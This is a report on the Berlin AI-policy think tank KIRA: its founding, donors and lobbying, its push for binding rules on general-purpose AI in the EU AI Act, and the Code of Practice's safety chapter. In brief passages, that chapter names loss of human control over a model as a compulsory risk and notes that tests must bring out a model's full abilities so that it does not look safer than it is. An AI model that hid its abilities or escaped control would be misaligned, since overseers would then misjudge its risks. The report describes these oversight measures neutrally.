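# The KIRA Center for AI Risks and Impacts: founding, people and work since 2023

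## Founding in 2023, legal form, people and money

The KIRA Center for AI Risks and Impacts is a small nonprofit think tank in Berlin that works on AI policy. The acronym comes from its German name, *Zentrum für KI-Risiken und -Auswirkungen*. Daniel Privitera founded it in 2023 and still runs it. KIRA studies the effects of advanced AI on society, explains the technology to politicians and the public, and lobbies the German government and parliament. Its funding comes from donations, which totaled between 170,001 and 180,000 euros in 2025.

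KIRA's main subject is general-purpose AI, which the science news service idw describes as AI systems that can handle a broad range of tasks. It notes that many people first experienced such systems through ChatGPT. "Narrow" AI, such as driver-assistance software, does one kind of job. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both kinds, and KIRA had lobbied for it to include general-purpose AI.

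The most detailed public source on KIRA is the German lobby register, in which those who lobby the Bundestag (the federal parliament) or the federal government must declare who they are, what they want and who pays for it. According to a checklist from the Bundestagsverwaltung (2023), the parliament's administration, organisations must declare their lobbying staff in full-time equivalents, their main sources of income in descending order, their yearly spending on lobbying, and any public grants, gifts and membership fees. Amounts are given in bands of 10,000 euros. KIRA fills in the form itself, so the entries are good evidence of what it declared and when, but weaker evidence where the form leaves room for judgement, such as how much of a working week counts as lobbying.

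### Founding date and founder

KIRA filed its first declaration, the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024), on 2 January 2024. It had no annual accounts to attach because, it said, it was newly founded in 2023. Its first annual accounts, the *Jahresabschluss zum 31. Dezember 2023* (2025), point to a more precise founding date, as they run from 15 March to 31 December 2023.

15 March 2023 is the best available date for the start of the company, but its formal entry in the commercial register may have come somewhat later. The founders of a German limited company first sign its articles of association before a notary, and the company gains full legal existence later, when the court enters it in the register. A first financial year can begin at the earlier step. KIRA's accounts contain its register number (HRB 251628, at the Charlottenburg court in Berlin) but no date of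 entry.

AIDAQ's speaker biography, *Daniel Privitera*, calls Privitera "founder and Executive Director". The lobby register lists him as *Geschäftsführer*, the managing director who legally represents the company. He is also called "co-founder", which would imply at least one other founder, but the register entries, the accounts and the biographies of KIRA's staff don't name one. "Founder" is therefore the better-supported title, though this does not rule out partners. The accounts list the managing director's pay under a heading for directors who are also shareholders, so Privitera evidently owns at least part of KIRA, but they don't include a list of shareholders.

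### A charitable company with little capital

KIRA is a *gemeinnützige Unternehmergesellschaft* (gUG), a German limited company with charitable status that founders can set up with very little capital. KIRA's share capital is 1,500 euros, while an ordinary German limited company needs 25,000. In return for the lower requirement, the law requires a gUG to put a quarter of each year's surplus into a statutory reserve. KIRA's first accounts show a surplus of 54,187.66 euros, of which it put a quarter, 13,546.92 euros, into the reserve.

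Because KIRA has charitable status, it can issue receipts that donors use to reduce their taxes, and it has to spend its money on the purposes in its articles of association instead of paying profits to shareholders. It may still earn money from sales. In 2023 it took in 14,935 euros this way, nearly all of it in a commercial branch that the accounts separate from the charitable work. The accounts do not identify the customers or the service, and KIRA had no sales income in 2024.

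### Two descriptions of the purpose

The German tax code lists the purposes a charity can have, and KIRA's articles of association use two of them. Implisense's company database profile, *Kira-Zentrum für KI-Risiken und -Auswirkungen gUG (haftungsbeschränkt)*, reproduces the text. The first purpose is to support the democratic state, especially by informing people about the dangers advanced AI could pose to it and about strategies for developing and using AI safely. The second is public and vocational education, especially about the possible social consequences of advanced AI.

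The articles foresee a fairly wide range of activities:

- events, such as workshops for public authorities and ministries, symposia with researchers, journalists and civil society, and courses lasting several weeks;
- content for social media, television and other platforms, including discussion formats and explanations of the technology;
- support for people or organisations that work for a safe use of AI compatible with democracy, for example through prizes or scholarships with transparent criteria;
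- founding or supporting other charities with similar aims.

KIRA describes itself differently in the lobby register, as a think tank that examines the social effects of advanced AI, helps decision-makers and the wider population understand it, and encourages dialogue between science, politics, business and civil society. Its stated aim is a future in which advanced AI systems are "useful, safe and fair". It says it works towards this through research, public relations, workshops and bringing interested parties together.

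Both texts include education and workshops, but they differ in emphasis, probably not just because of legal drafting. The articles focus mainly on dangers, while the register text covers both opportunities and risks and adds fairness as a goal. Research is the first means listed in the register but is not among the activities in the articles. The articles also include prizes, scholarships and support for other charities, which the register text omits, and the accounts for 2023 and 2024 show no expense under any such heading. KIRA seems to have started with a mandate broad enough for a grant-giving education charity and used it to run a policy think tank.

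The headings of the company's accounts still reflect the earlier emphasis, with the words *Aufklärung über KI Gefahren* ("education about AI dangers") next to the company's name. This is more likely a description of the business than a former name, since the same accounts give the official name in full.

KIRA used the same register text in January 2024 and in its declaration of 30 June 2026 (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). By the later date it had added two lobbying projects, one for a German AI security institute and one for more computing capacity.

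### The people

Privitera is the only managing director listed in any of the entries. The first register entry names him as a representative of the company but not among the people who lobby for it, while the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024) of 16 April 2024 includes him in that group. AIDAQ's biography also lists him as a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and as a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks.

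Anton Leicht was the only lobbying employee listed in the first entry, and he was also listed in June 2026. Until December 2022 he worked as a research assistant to a member of the Bundestag who is not named in the register. That background is useful for an organisation of KIRA's size, since much of its declared work is explaining AI to people in such offices.

Philip Fox is a philosopher by training. His contributor biography at Tech Policy Press, *Philip Fox*, lists a doctorate from Humboldt University of Berlin, policy work at KIRA and co-authorship of the International AI Safety Report. KIRA's Lobbyregister declaration of 18 December 2025 (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025) does not list him, and he appears there by June 2026, but he had joined well before that. In March 2025, he and Leicht published *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* (Fox and Leicht, 2025)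 under KIRA's name in a specialist briefing of the newspaper *Tagesspiegel*. The article argued for a German AI security institute, and KIRA sent it to four federal ministries and offices.

Fox's case shows the limits of the list, which covers only people who lobby directly and is only as current as KIRA's latest update. KIRA may employ others who do not lobby directly. Neither the register entries nor the accounts document any advisers from KIRA's early period.

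### Donations, lobbying costs and posts

The table shows KIRA's declarations for its first three financial years. The exact donation totals come from its accounts, including the *Jahresabschluss zum 31. Dezember 2024* (2025). Only the donation band is available for 2025, because the entry of June 2026 still had the 2024 accounts attached. The table counts only lobbying posts, not KIRA's total staff.

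| | 2023 (from 15 March) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations, declared band (EUR) | 70,001–80,000 | 140,001–150,000 | 170,001–180,000 |
| Donations, exact figure (EUR) | 74,500 | 147,500 | – |
| Lobbying costs (EUR) | 20,001–30,000 | 40,001–50,000 | 110,001–120,000 |
| Lobbying posts, full-time equivalents | 2.00 | 1.20 | 2.25 |
| Named donors (EUR) | GTR Foundation (30,001–40,000); Reinhard Wiesemann (10,001–20,000) | Reinhard Wiesemann (50,001–60,000); Joel Richard (40,001–50,000); GTR Foundation (30,001–40,000) | GTR Foundation (110,001–120,000); Reinhard Wiesemann (30,001–40,000); Mercator Stiftung (10,001–20,000) |

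The donation figures agree where the declarations and accounts overlap. This gives some reassurance but is not the same as an audit. NUMB3RS Berlin, a firm of tax advisers, prepared both sets of accounts from KIRA's own books and receipts and states that it did not check them.

For 2024, KIRA declared business activity as its second source of funds after donations, but its accounts for that year show no sales. KIRA made its yearly update in February 2025, before the tax advisers finished the 2024 accounts in December 2025, so the item may have stayed in the form from the year before.

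KIRA declared two full-time lobbying posts for 2023 and 1.20 for 2024, but this fall should not be read as a sign that it was shrinking. Its staff costs rose almost sixfold, from 15,190 euros in nine and a half months of 2023 to 90,362 euros in 2024. The managing director received 8,000 euros of the 2023 total and 60,000 of the 2024 total. The 2023 sum is too small to pay for two full-time posts. Either the two men worked largely without pay or for only part of the period, or KIRA counted people rather than full-time posts, which would fit the entry of April 2024 that lists exactly two lobbyists.

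Lobbying costs are a better guide, though still a rough one. In 2023 KIRA spent about 35,250 euros, and the band it declared for lobbying was 57 to 85 percent of that. In 2024 total spending quadrupled to about 142,800 euros, and the share for lobbying fell to between 28 and 35 percent. KIRA spent 27,400 euros that year, close to a fifth of the total, on travel and accommodation. In 2025 lobbying costs more than doubled, while donations grew by roughly a fifth. Lobbying's share of spending cannot be calculated without accounts for 2025, but lobbying costs equalled at least 61 percent of the year's donations. The increase coincides with KIRA's turn to proposals aimed at the federal government, which involve the kind of contact the register is meant to record.

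### The donors

KIRA has to name a donor only if the gift exceeds both 10,000 euros and a tenth of the year's donations. In 2023 the two named donors gave at most 60,000 of the 74,500 euros, so at least 14,500 came from smaller gifts that KIRA did not have to itemise. By 2025 the share from named donors had grown to at least 83 percent, given by three donors. KIRA declared no membership fees and no public grants above 10,000 euros from 2023 to 2025, and it lobbies only on its own behalf.

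The GTR Foundation was the largest donor in 2025, giving between 61 and 71 percent of all donations. Its share is a range because both its donations and the total are reported in bands. Using the exact totals from the accounts for earlier years, its share was 40 to 54 percent in 2023 and 20 to 27 percent in 2024, when Wiesemann gave more.

The register gives only the foundation's name, which matches that of a Berlin charity. Implisense's *GTR Foundation gGmbH* lists broad purposes for the charity, including research, public education, climate protection and disaster protection. The initials stand for Global Technology Risk, and the technology investor Jan Beckers is behind the charity. A grants directory, Granted AI's *Global Technology Risk Foundation AI Governance Grants*, lists its interests as auditing language models, interpretability (research into how such models work internally) and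 global AI governance. Such directories are not strong sources, and the link to KIRA's donor rests on the matching name and shared city, but the funding interests make it very plausible.

KIRA depends considerably on one donor, the GTR Foundation, for its funding. At the end of 2024 KIRA had 67,388 euros in the bank, enough for less than six months at that year's rate of spending. The foundation's gift for 2025 was well above that sum, so KIRA could not have replaced it out of savings. If the foundation withdrew, KIRA would have to find another large donor quickly or cut its work.

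The foundation's share of donations is poor evidence of whether it influences what KIRA argues. KIRA declared the gifts as donations towards its general charitable purpose, which suggests that they were not payments for a particular study or campaign. It has supported binding rules on general-purpose AI since 2023, and it had published its case for a security institute by March 2025, after a year in which the foundation supplied about a quarter of its donations or less. Both positions therefore came before the year in which KIRA depended most on the foundation. But the foundation has been a donor from the start, and a funder interested in AI governance may simply choose an organisation whose views it already shares. It would then not need to give instructions, and a lobby register would not show the shared views.

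## The AI Act negotiations, 2023 to 2024

KIRA was a few months old when the AI Act negotiators took up the question it cared about most, whether the law should bind the companies that develop general-purpose AI. The European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT appeared, and had written it for AI with a fixed purpose. If software sorts job applications, for example, lawmakers can grade the risk of that use and set duties to match. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, and its developer sells access to other companies, which build the model into products the developer may never see.

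Lawmakers had begun to deal with this gap before KIRA existed (Kohn and van Neerven 2023, *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*). In 2021 the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, added an article that exempted general-purpose AI unless someone sold or used it for a purpose the Act covered. Later drafts added duties for general-purpose AI that could end up in high-risk uses, but the Council put off much of the substance. According to the CDU/CSU-Fraktion, the conservative group in the Bundestag, the Council agreed in December 2022 to keep generative AI largely out of the Act and to have the Commission study the effects first. In June 2023 the Parliament instead proposed duties for every "foundation model", the usual term at the time for a large model that others can adapt to many tasks.

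In its lobby register entry, the Lobbyregister's *AI Act* (2024), KIRA says that the Act originally covered only narrow AI and that it campaigned to add general-purpose AI. The 2021 draft did cover only narrow AI, but when KIRA started in March 2023, negotiators were already discussing the addition and had yet to settle how much of it to keep.

### The dispute over foundation models

In a trilogue, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate the text of a law behind closed doors. Spain, which held the Council presidency in late 2023, negotiated for the member states. Before the session of 24 October, it proposed tiered obligations. According to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), all foundation models would face transparency requirements, and "very capable" ones, as measured by computing power, would face further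 requirements. A third tier would cover general-purpose systems with very many users. The Parliament gave up its demand for uniform rules, and an agreement looked close.

Negotiations broke down on 9 November, when Germany, France and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in a Council working group. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, the three governments circulated a joint paper on 18 November, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023).

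They argued that the risks lie in the application of AI systems and not in the technology, so the Act should regulate applications. They did not want to write untested norms into law, and they wanted European developers to have a chance to emerge. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead of binding rules. Each developer would have to publish a model card with details such as the model's size, intended use, known limits and the results of bias and security tests. A governance body could check the cards, and companies could report breaches to it. Sanctions would be introduced only if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches, and only after an observation period and an impact assessment.

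The governments also rejected any division into two tiers, although the upper tier would have applied mainly to American companies. Simple protection of their own companies therefore doesn't easily explain the rejection. The Decoder reported a different concern, that a code binding only the large, mostly US providers could reduce trust in smaller European ones.

Kohn and van Neerven attribute the change of course to pressure from national AI companies, above all Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France, which feared falling further behind US firms with far more money, data and computing power. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced, Mistral's Arthur Mensch made the case on principle, arguing that the law bans malware without regulating the programming language C, which people can use to write it.

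Much of organised industry agreed. The main German and French business federations, BDI and MEDEF, wrote to the negotiators to oppose the two-tier plan, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 17 November. DigitalEurope, the technology industry's European association, pointed out in its *Joint statement* (2023) that barely 3 percent of the world's AI "unicorns" (start-ups worth over a billion dollars) came from the EU.

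The cost argument is weaker for developers of large models than for their customers. At a briefing by the Science Media Center (2024), one expert said that developing such a model is so expensive that compliance costs are typically no problem, even for a start-up. The expert said these costs are a considerable hurdle for small and medium-sized firms, especially in high-risk fields.

The German AI Association (2023), known in German as the KI Bundesverband, had both groups among its more than 400 members, and its position reflected their competing interests. It agreed with the three governments on regulating uses and rejecting tiers. But it warned that a small company building a medical or financial product on someone else's model faces a liability risk it cannot manage unless the developer documents what the model can do. The association therefore wanted a clear list of minimum requirements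 for developers. ERT (2023), a forum of large European industrial companies, likewise asked that developers be required to pass on information about training data, model parameters and tests. A good part of industry therefore wanted some duties on developers, and the main disagreement was over how far those duties should go.

### KIRA's case for binding rules

Privitera explained KIRA's view in an interview on 24 November, six days after the joint paper, under the headline "We should limit strict rules to the strongest AI models". Visser (2023), in *AI Act*, summed up Privitera's argument as a warning that Europe would suffer if it let US developers write their own rules.

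The governments worried that binding rules would make European developers less competitive, but Privitera feared that Europe would be harmed without such rules because the leading developers were American. His limit on the strict rules also met part of the industry's objection, since Aleph Alpha and Mistral had much less computing power than their US rivals and a high enough threshold would probably have spared them the strict duties, at least at first.

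In the register, KIRA says it wanted binding transparency and evaluation duties, and that providers of general-purpose AI, not only users, should be responsible for meeting them.

The reason for starting with providers is that they control things their customers cannot change. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, set out this argument at length in *Protect the EU AI Act*. It pointed out that a company building an application can reduce a model's errors but cannot undo choices of data and design made during training. It also doubted that voluntary codes would hold, because the Commission could not stop X, formerly Twitter, from leaving the EU's code on disinformation. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023) added that the joint proposal would move the costs of compliance and liability from the biggest AI companies to thousands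 of smaller firms and public agencies.

The three governments' joint paper provided for a possible supervisory body and possible later penalties. The institute therefore overstated its criticism when it called the plan a complete exemption, as did Bareis when he saw no external check and no sanctions in it. A milder form of the criticism holds, because the body "could" check model cards but would not have to, and a developer who ignored the code would face no penalties until the EU had set up a system of sanctions.

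KIRA's position also drew an objection from those who wanted stricter rules. At a Science Media Center (2023) briefing on 7 December, an expert said that models weaker than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest, could also carry significant risks. This would be a large gap in KIRA's proposal if weaker models had no duties at all, but a much smaller one if every provider had transparency duties and only the strongest models faced strict rules, which is the arrangement the negotiators chose.

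### How the tiered rule works

On 19 November, the Commission had proposed a compromise that kept two tiers but softened the duties. The talks were still deadlocked on 27 November. According to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, the Spanish presidency still did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, while the Parliament insisted on binding rules for models with systemic risk. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. The table compares it with the earlier proposals.

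| Proposal | All foundation models | Most powerful models |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | Binding duties | No separate tier |
| Spanish presidency, 5 November | Technical documentation, proof of compliance with copyright law | Also registration, assessment of systemic risks, audits |
| Germany, France and Italy, 18 November | Model cards under a code of conduct, no sanctions at first | No separate tier |
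| Commission, 19 November | Model cards | Also additional monitoring |
| Agreement, 8 December | Binding transparency duties | Also evaluation, risk assessment, adversarial testing, reports on incidents and energy use |

Under the agreed rule, a provider first has to establish whether its model is general-purpose. If it is, the provider's basic duties are to write technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data.

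The next step is to check whether the model also belongs in the upper tier, for models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that could spread widely through the economy and society. The final Act presumes that it does if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens needs about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 3 × 10^25, three times the threshold. Its provider must also test it for dangerous weaknesses, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents.

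Industry's main objection was that this number does not measure risk. The European AI Forum, in a statement Aleph Alpha co-signed, denied any correlation between training operations and capabilities. That goes too far. Developers paid for ever larger training runs because these tended to produce better models. KI Bundesverband's *EU AI Act* (2023), the association's response to the deal, argues more convincingly that the trend was towards smaller models that need less hardware. If a developer learns to build the larger model in the example with a fifth of the computation, the model needs 6 × 10^24 operations and falls below the threshold, although it is no less capable.

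The Act has some protection against this. The Commission can place a model in the upper tier on other grounds, such as its number of business users, and can adjust the threshold, while a provider can argue that its model does not belong there. The KI Bundesverband found these extra criteria too vague to plan around. The *Joint letter from European industry players* (2023) favoured tests of what a model can do, which come closer to the actual risk. But such tests require a finished model and agreement on what to test, whereas a developer can estimate the computation before training starts. The threshold is defensible as a first filter, provided the Commission keeps it up to date.

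The deal closely matches KIRA's known demands. The Act covers general-purpose AI and sets binding rules for providers. Transparency duties apply to all general-purpose models except some open-source ones, and the evaluation duty applies only to the upper tier, in line with Privitera's call to limit strict rules to the strongest models. It is less clear whether KIRA would have set the threshold at 10^25, because neither the interview's headline and summary nor the register entry contains a figure.

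### The German vote

The member states still had to approve the deal, and Germany's approval was in doubt for weeks. Digital minister Volker Wissing and his party, the liberal FDP, wanted looser requirements. KIRA urged the federal government to vote for the text.

KIRA seems to have declared its appeal for German approval only afterwards. In its Lobbyregister entry of 16 April 2024, it declared only that it had sought binding rules for general-purpose models and systems such as ChatGPT. The June 2026 version includes the appeal but does not say when KIRA made it.

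On 30 January 2024 Wissing gave up his opposition. He called the text an acceptable compromise and said he had won improvements for small and medium-sized companies, Mangin reported in *Artificial intelligence*. On 2 February the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, including Germany's, approved the Act unanimously. The ministers formally adopted it on 21 May, according to the Council of the European Union's *Abstimmungsergebnis* (2024).

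### How much influence KIRA had

KIRA got what it asked for twice, first in the trilogue and then in the Council. Judging by the dates, it probably did not play a large role in the trilogue outcome. Spain had proposed tiers in October, the Commission had reintroduced them five days before Privitera's interview appeared, and the Parliament had demanded binding rules since June.

The Future of Life Institute made much the same case as KIRA, and AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November to warn against dropping foundation models from the Act. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that Germany's data protection authorities also opposed self-regulation. *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023) described an open letter to the leaders of France, Italy and Germany and a YouGov poll in which more than two thirds of respondents favoured regulating foundation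 models, though the poll came from Control AI, which campaigned for such rules. KIRA was a small part of this campaign, with two declared lobbyists and at most 30,000 euros for lobbying in 2023. Its register entry on the Act lists no meeting, letter or addressee from which a particular effect could be traced.

The coalition's own politics explain the German vote well enough, although KIRA's influence is somewhat easier to imagine here because it worked in Berlin and the decision lay with the federal government. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU*, reported that Wissing was isolated among his coalition partners and had to drop his reservations. Even the KI Bundesverband (2024), the industry association that had criticised the threshold, warned on 26 January that a German rejection was risky, because the coming European elections could leave companies in uncertainty for months.

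## From the law to its implementation, 2024 to 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but it did not specify exactly what developers had to do. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay" and give their models an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, but the Act does not set a deadline in days or describe the attackers that the protection must withstand. Lawmakers left such details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts were to write before the rules for general-purpose AI began to apply on 2 August 2025. The binding duties KIRA had sought in 2023 therefore depended heavily on the Code's wording. If it was loose, a provider could meet the evaluation duty with a few easy tests.

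### How the experts wrote the Code

The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI, ran the process. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Office set up four working groups and appointed their chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had put themselves forward. Nearly 1,000 participants, including AI companies, civil society groups and academics, joined the first meeting on 30 September 2024. They could comment in meetings or in writing. Because the Code was mainly for model providers, they also had separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs.

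The first draft came out on 14 November 2024 and drew 354 written responses, according to the European Commission. The second followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. The experts missed their May deadline and delivered the final version on 10 July, three weeks before the rules began to apply. Together, the three drafts drew more than 1,600 responses, according to the AI Office's closing message, which the picture agencies' association CEPIC published.

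The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) lists 16 commitments on safety and security, and the final version has ten. This reduction does not prove that the experts weakened the Code, since one commitment can contain many duties. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), counted 40 measures in the whole final Code.

Privitera was a vice-chair of Working Group 3, on technical risk mitigation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-founder of the UK's AI Safety Institute, was the other vice-chair, according to the Commission's announcement, reproduced in Sharing4Good's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place*. IEU Monitoring (2024) dates the announcement to 30 September 2024. The title page of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice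 for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) shows that Privitera still held the post when the Code appeared, so he served for a little over nine months.

The chairs and vice-chairs sorted the comments, led the discussions, wrote the drafts and presented their work to the member states and the European Parliament. They could not give the Code legal weight, because the AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, were responsible for assessing it. Nine people from three working groups wrote the Safety and Security chapter together, so no passage can be credited to Privitera alone. His group's subject corresponds most closely to the commitments on protective measures.

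### From identifying a risk to reporting an incident

The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A provider that signs it starts by writing a framework that sets out how it will test its models, which risks it will accept and who in the company is responsible. It then puts each model through a cycle of assessment before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text.

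The provider begins by identifying risks. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

It must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights.

The provider then analyzes the risk. If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, the provider describes how this could happen, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. One possible test compares how well people do a task with and without the model. The tests must be at least state of the art, and the provider must try to bring out the model's full abilities, since a test that misses some of them would make the model look safer than it is.

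The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must already have defined measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. In the biological example, a model at a lower tier might explain textbook material, while one at a higher tier might guide a beginner through laboratory work. The provider adds a safety margin because tests can miss abilities and users can bypass safeguards. If the risk is too high, the provider must hold back or restrict the model, add protection such as filters or limited access, and repeat the assessment.

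A separate commitment requires providers to protect their models against theft by, among others, a group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to a million euros on the attack. A provider is exempt if its model is less capable than one that anyone can already download, since stealing it would add little danger.

By the time it releases a model, the provider must send the AI Office a report with the test results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. A provider acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version. It generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models. It also has to give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed.

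The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. It runs from the day the provider learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved.

| Harm to which the model contributed | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
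| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Providers have less time to report a cybersecurity breach than a death, probably because a breach can keep spreading. They update an open case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

### Objections and replies

Some of the Act's own negotiators thought the Code demanded too little. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that seven members of the European Parliament protested against the third draft because assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary". The final text partly addresses this objection by requiring a provider to consider such risks when it draws up its list. The provider decides through its own analysis whether they count as systemic, but it must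 include the four compulsory risks. The co-chairs of the Parliament's working group on the Act welcomed the final Code, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

Companies, by contrast, complained that EU digital rules were burdensome and called for a delay, which the Commission refused, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission replied that signing would reduce paperwork and give companies more legal certainty. This is plausible, because a signatory can follow an agreed list instead of devising its own proof of compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Aleph Alpha and Mistral, which had resisted binding rules in 2023. Their signatures are only weak evidence that the safety duties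 are manageable, though, because those duties apply only to companies with systemic-risk models.

The chairs and vice-chairs also worried about the burden. In a statement published with the chapter, they explained that they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. But the threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover hundreds of models, many well behind the most advanced. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures other than computing power, or give providers a quick way to contest their classification. Privitera held a similar position in 2023, when he wanted strict rules only for the strongest models.

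Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding, unlike the self-regulation that Germany, France and Italy had proposed in 2023. A provider that does not sign must show in another way that it meets them. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. A more serious weakness is that each provider sets its own limit for acceptable risk. It has to justify that limit to the AI Office, so much depends on whether the office has enough staff to challenge a poor justification. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs doubted that it did, and called for 100 people in its AI safety unit, 200 for the Act as a whole, and a team to follow developments at the frontier.

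### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, access models to evaluate them, and restrict or recall them, powers listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Next Web reported in August 2026 that fines can reach 3 percent of a provider's global turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit therefore applies to any company with a turnover above 500 million euros. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

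Signing the Code does not protect a company from these powers. The Code's objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The signatories meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office to agree on how to apply the Code. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* described a session on how to predict when models will reach higher levels of risk.

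It is less clear how far the rules apply before a company releases a model. A company could argue that an incident during internal testing is part of research and so falls outside the Act. The Code's commitment on incidents covers a model's whole life, including development. That makes the argument harder for a signatory to use, although a voluntary code cannot extend the law's scope.

### The International AI Safety Report

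While he worked on the Code, Privitera was also lead writer of a review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI. Governments agreed on the review at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the UK commissioned Bengio to chair it. In his blog post *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio names the UN's climate panel as its model.

KIRA's role changed over time, according to the contributor lists in the interim edition (Bengio 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*), the first full edition (Bengio 2025, *International AI Safety Report*), two shorter updates and the second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

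| Edition | Daniel Privitera | Philip Fox |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Lead writer | Not listed |
| First full report, January 2025 | Lead writer | Member of the writing group |
| Updates, October and November 2025 | "Interim Lead 2026" | Member of the writing group |
| Second full report, February 2026 | Special adviser to the chair | Core writer |

Privitera, the only lead writer of the first two editions, was not a lead writer of the 2026 report, which Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led. He advised Bengio from February to July 2025, while the team planned that edition, and then became a consultant on it. The 2026 edition lists Anton Leicht, KIRA's first declared lobbying employee, as an informal reviewer without an affiliation.

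According to the 2026 edition, its lead writers direct a team of more than 30 people together with the chair and the chapter leaders. Outside specialists check early drafts. A combined draft then goes to experts nominated by governments, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups, and the writers decide which comments to adopt. The chair has final responsibility. The 2025 edition drew on 96 experts and lists no chapter leaders, so more of the coordination probably fell to Privitera and the scientific lead, Sören Mindermann.

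The 2026 edition describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. It recommends no particular policy, whereas KIRA lobbies for binding rules. The January 2025 report that Privitera led also recommended no policies, but the statement he signed as vice-chair that July asked the Commission for more staff and a narrower scope.

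The choices made in a review can still steer attention. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which the previous edition covered. But contributors could draw different political conclusions from the same evidence. Antonio Krüger, head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), was Germany's official nominee to the 2025 panel. In DFKI's press release, *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he saw the greatest danger in error-prone systems and wanted Germany to promote innovation in safety technology, not just regulate.

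Individuals, not KIRA, held these posts. The AI Office appointed Privitera as an independent expert, and KIRA does not appear on the title page of the Code. It appears in the safety reports only as his and Fox's affiliation. KIRA very likely gained expertise, contacts and standing from the work, especially as Privitera runs it and the staff is small, but neither the Code nor the reports are KIRA publications or statements of its policy. The Act had already fixed the duties before the Code was written, and Privitera was one of nine authors who had to take account of comments from the companies concerned. This weakens the objection, which opponents of strict rules might raise, that a campaigner for such rules helped to write the Code.

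## Proposals for a German AI security institute and more computing capacity, 2024 to 2026

While Privitera was helping to write the Code of Practice in Brussels, KIRA also worked on German AI policy. In *Germany needs bundled expertise in AI*, published in October 2024, Privitera and Leicht (2024) criticised Germany for responding to advanced AI with far too little determination. They wrote that other countries were quickly setting up AI security authorities, recruiting top technical staff and consulting experts from industry and science in special committees. They thought Germany urgently needed the same resolve because it would soon have to put the AI Act into practice. This reasoning is plausible, since national authorities supervise much of the Act, and officials who cannot judge a test of an AI system have to take the company's word for the result.

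### The plan of March 2025

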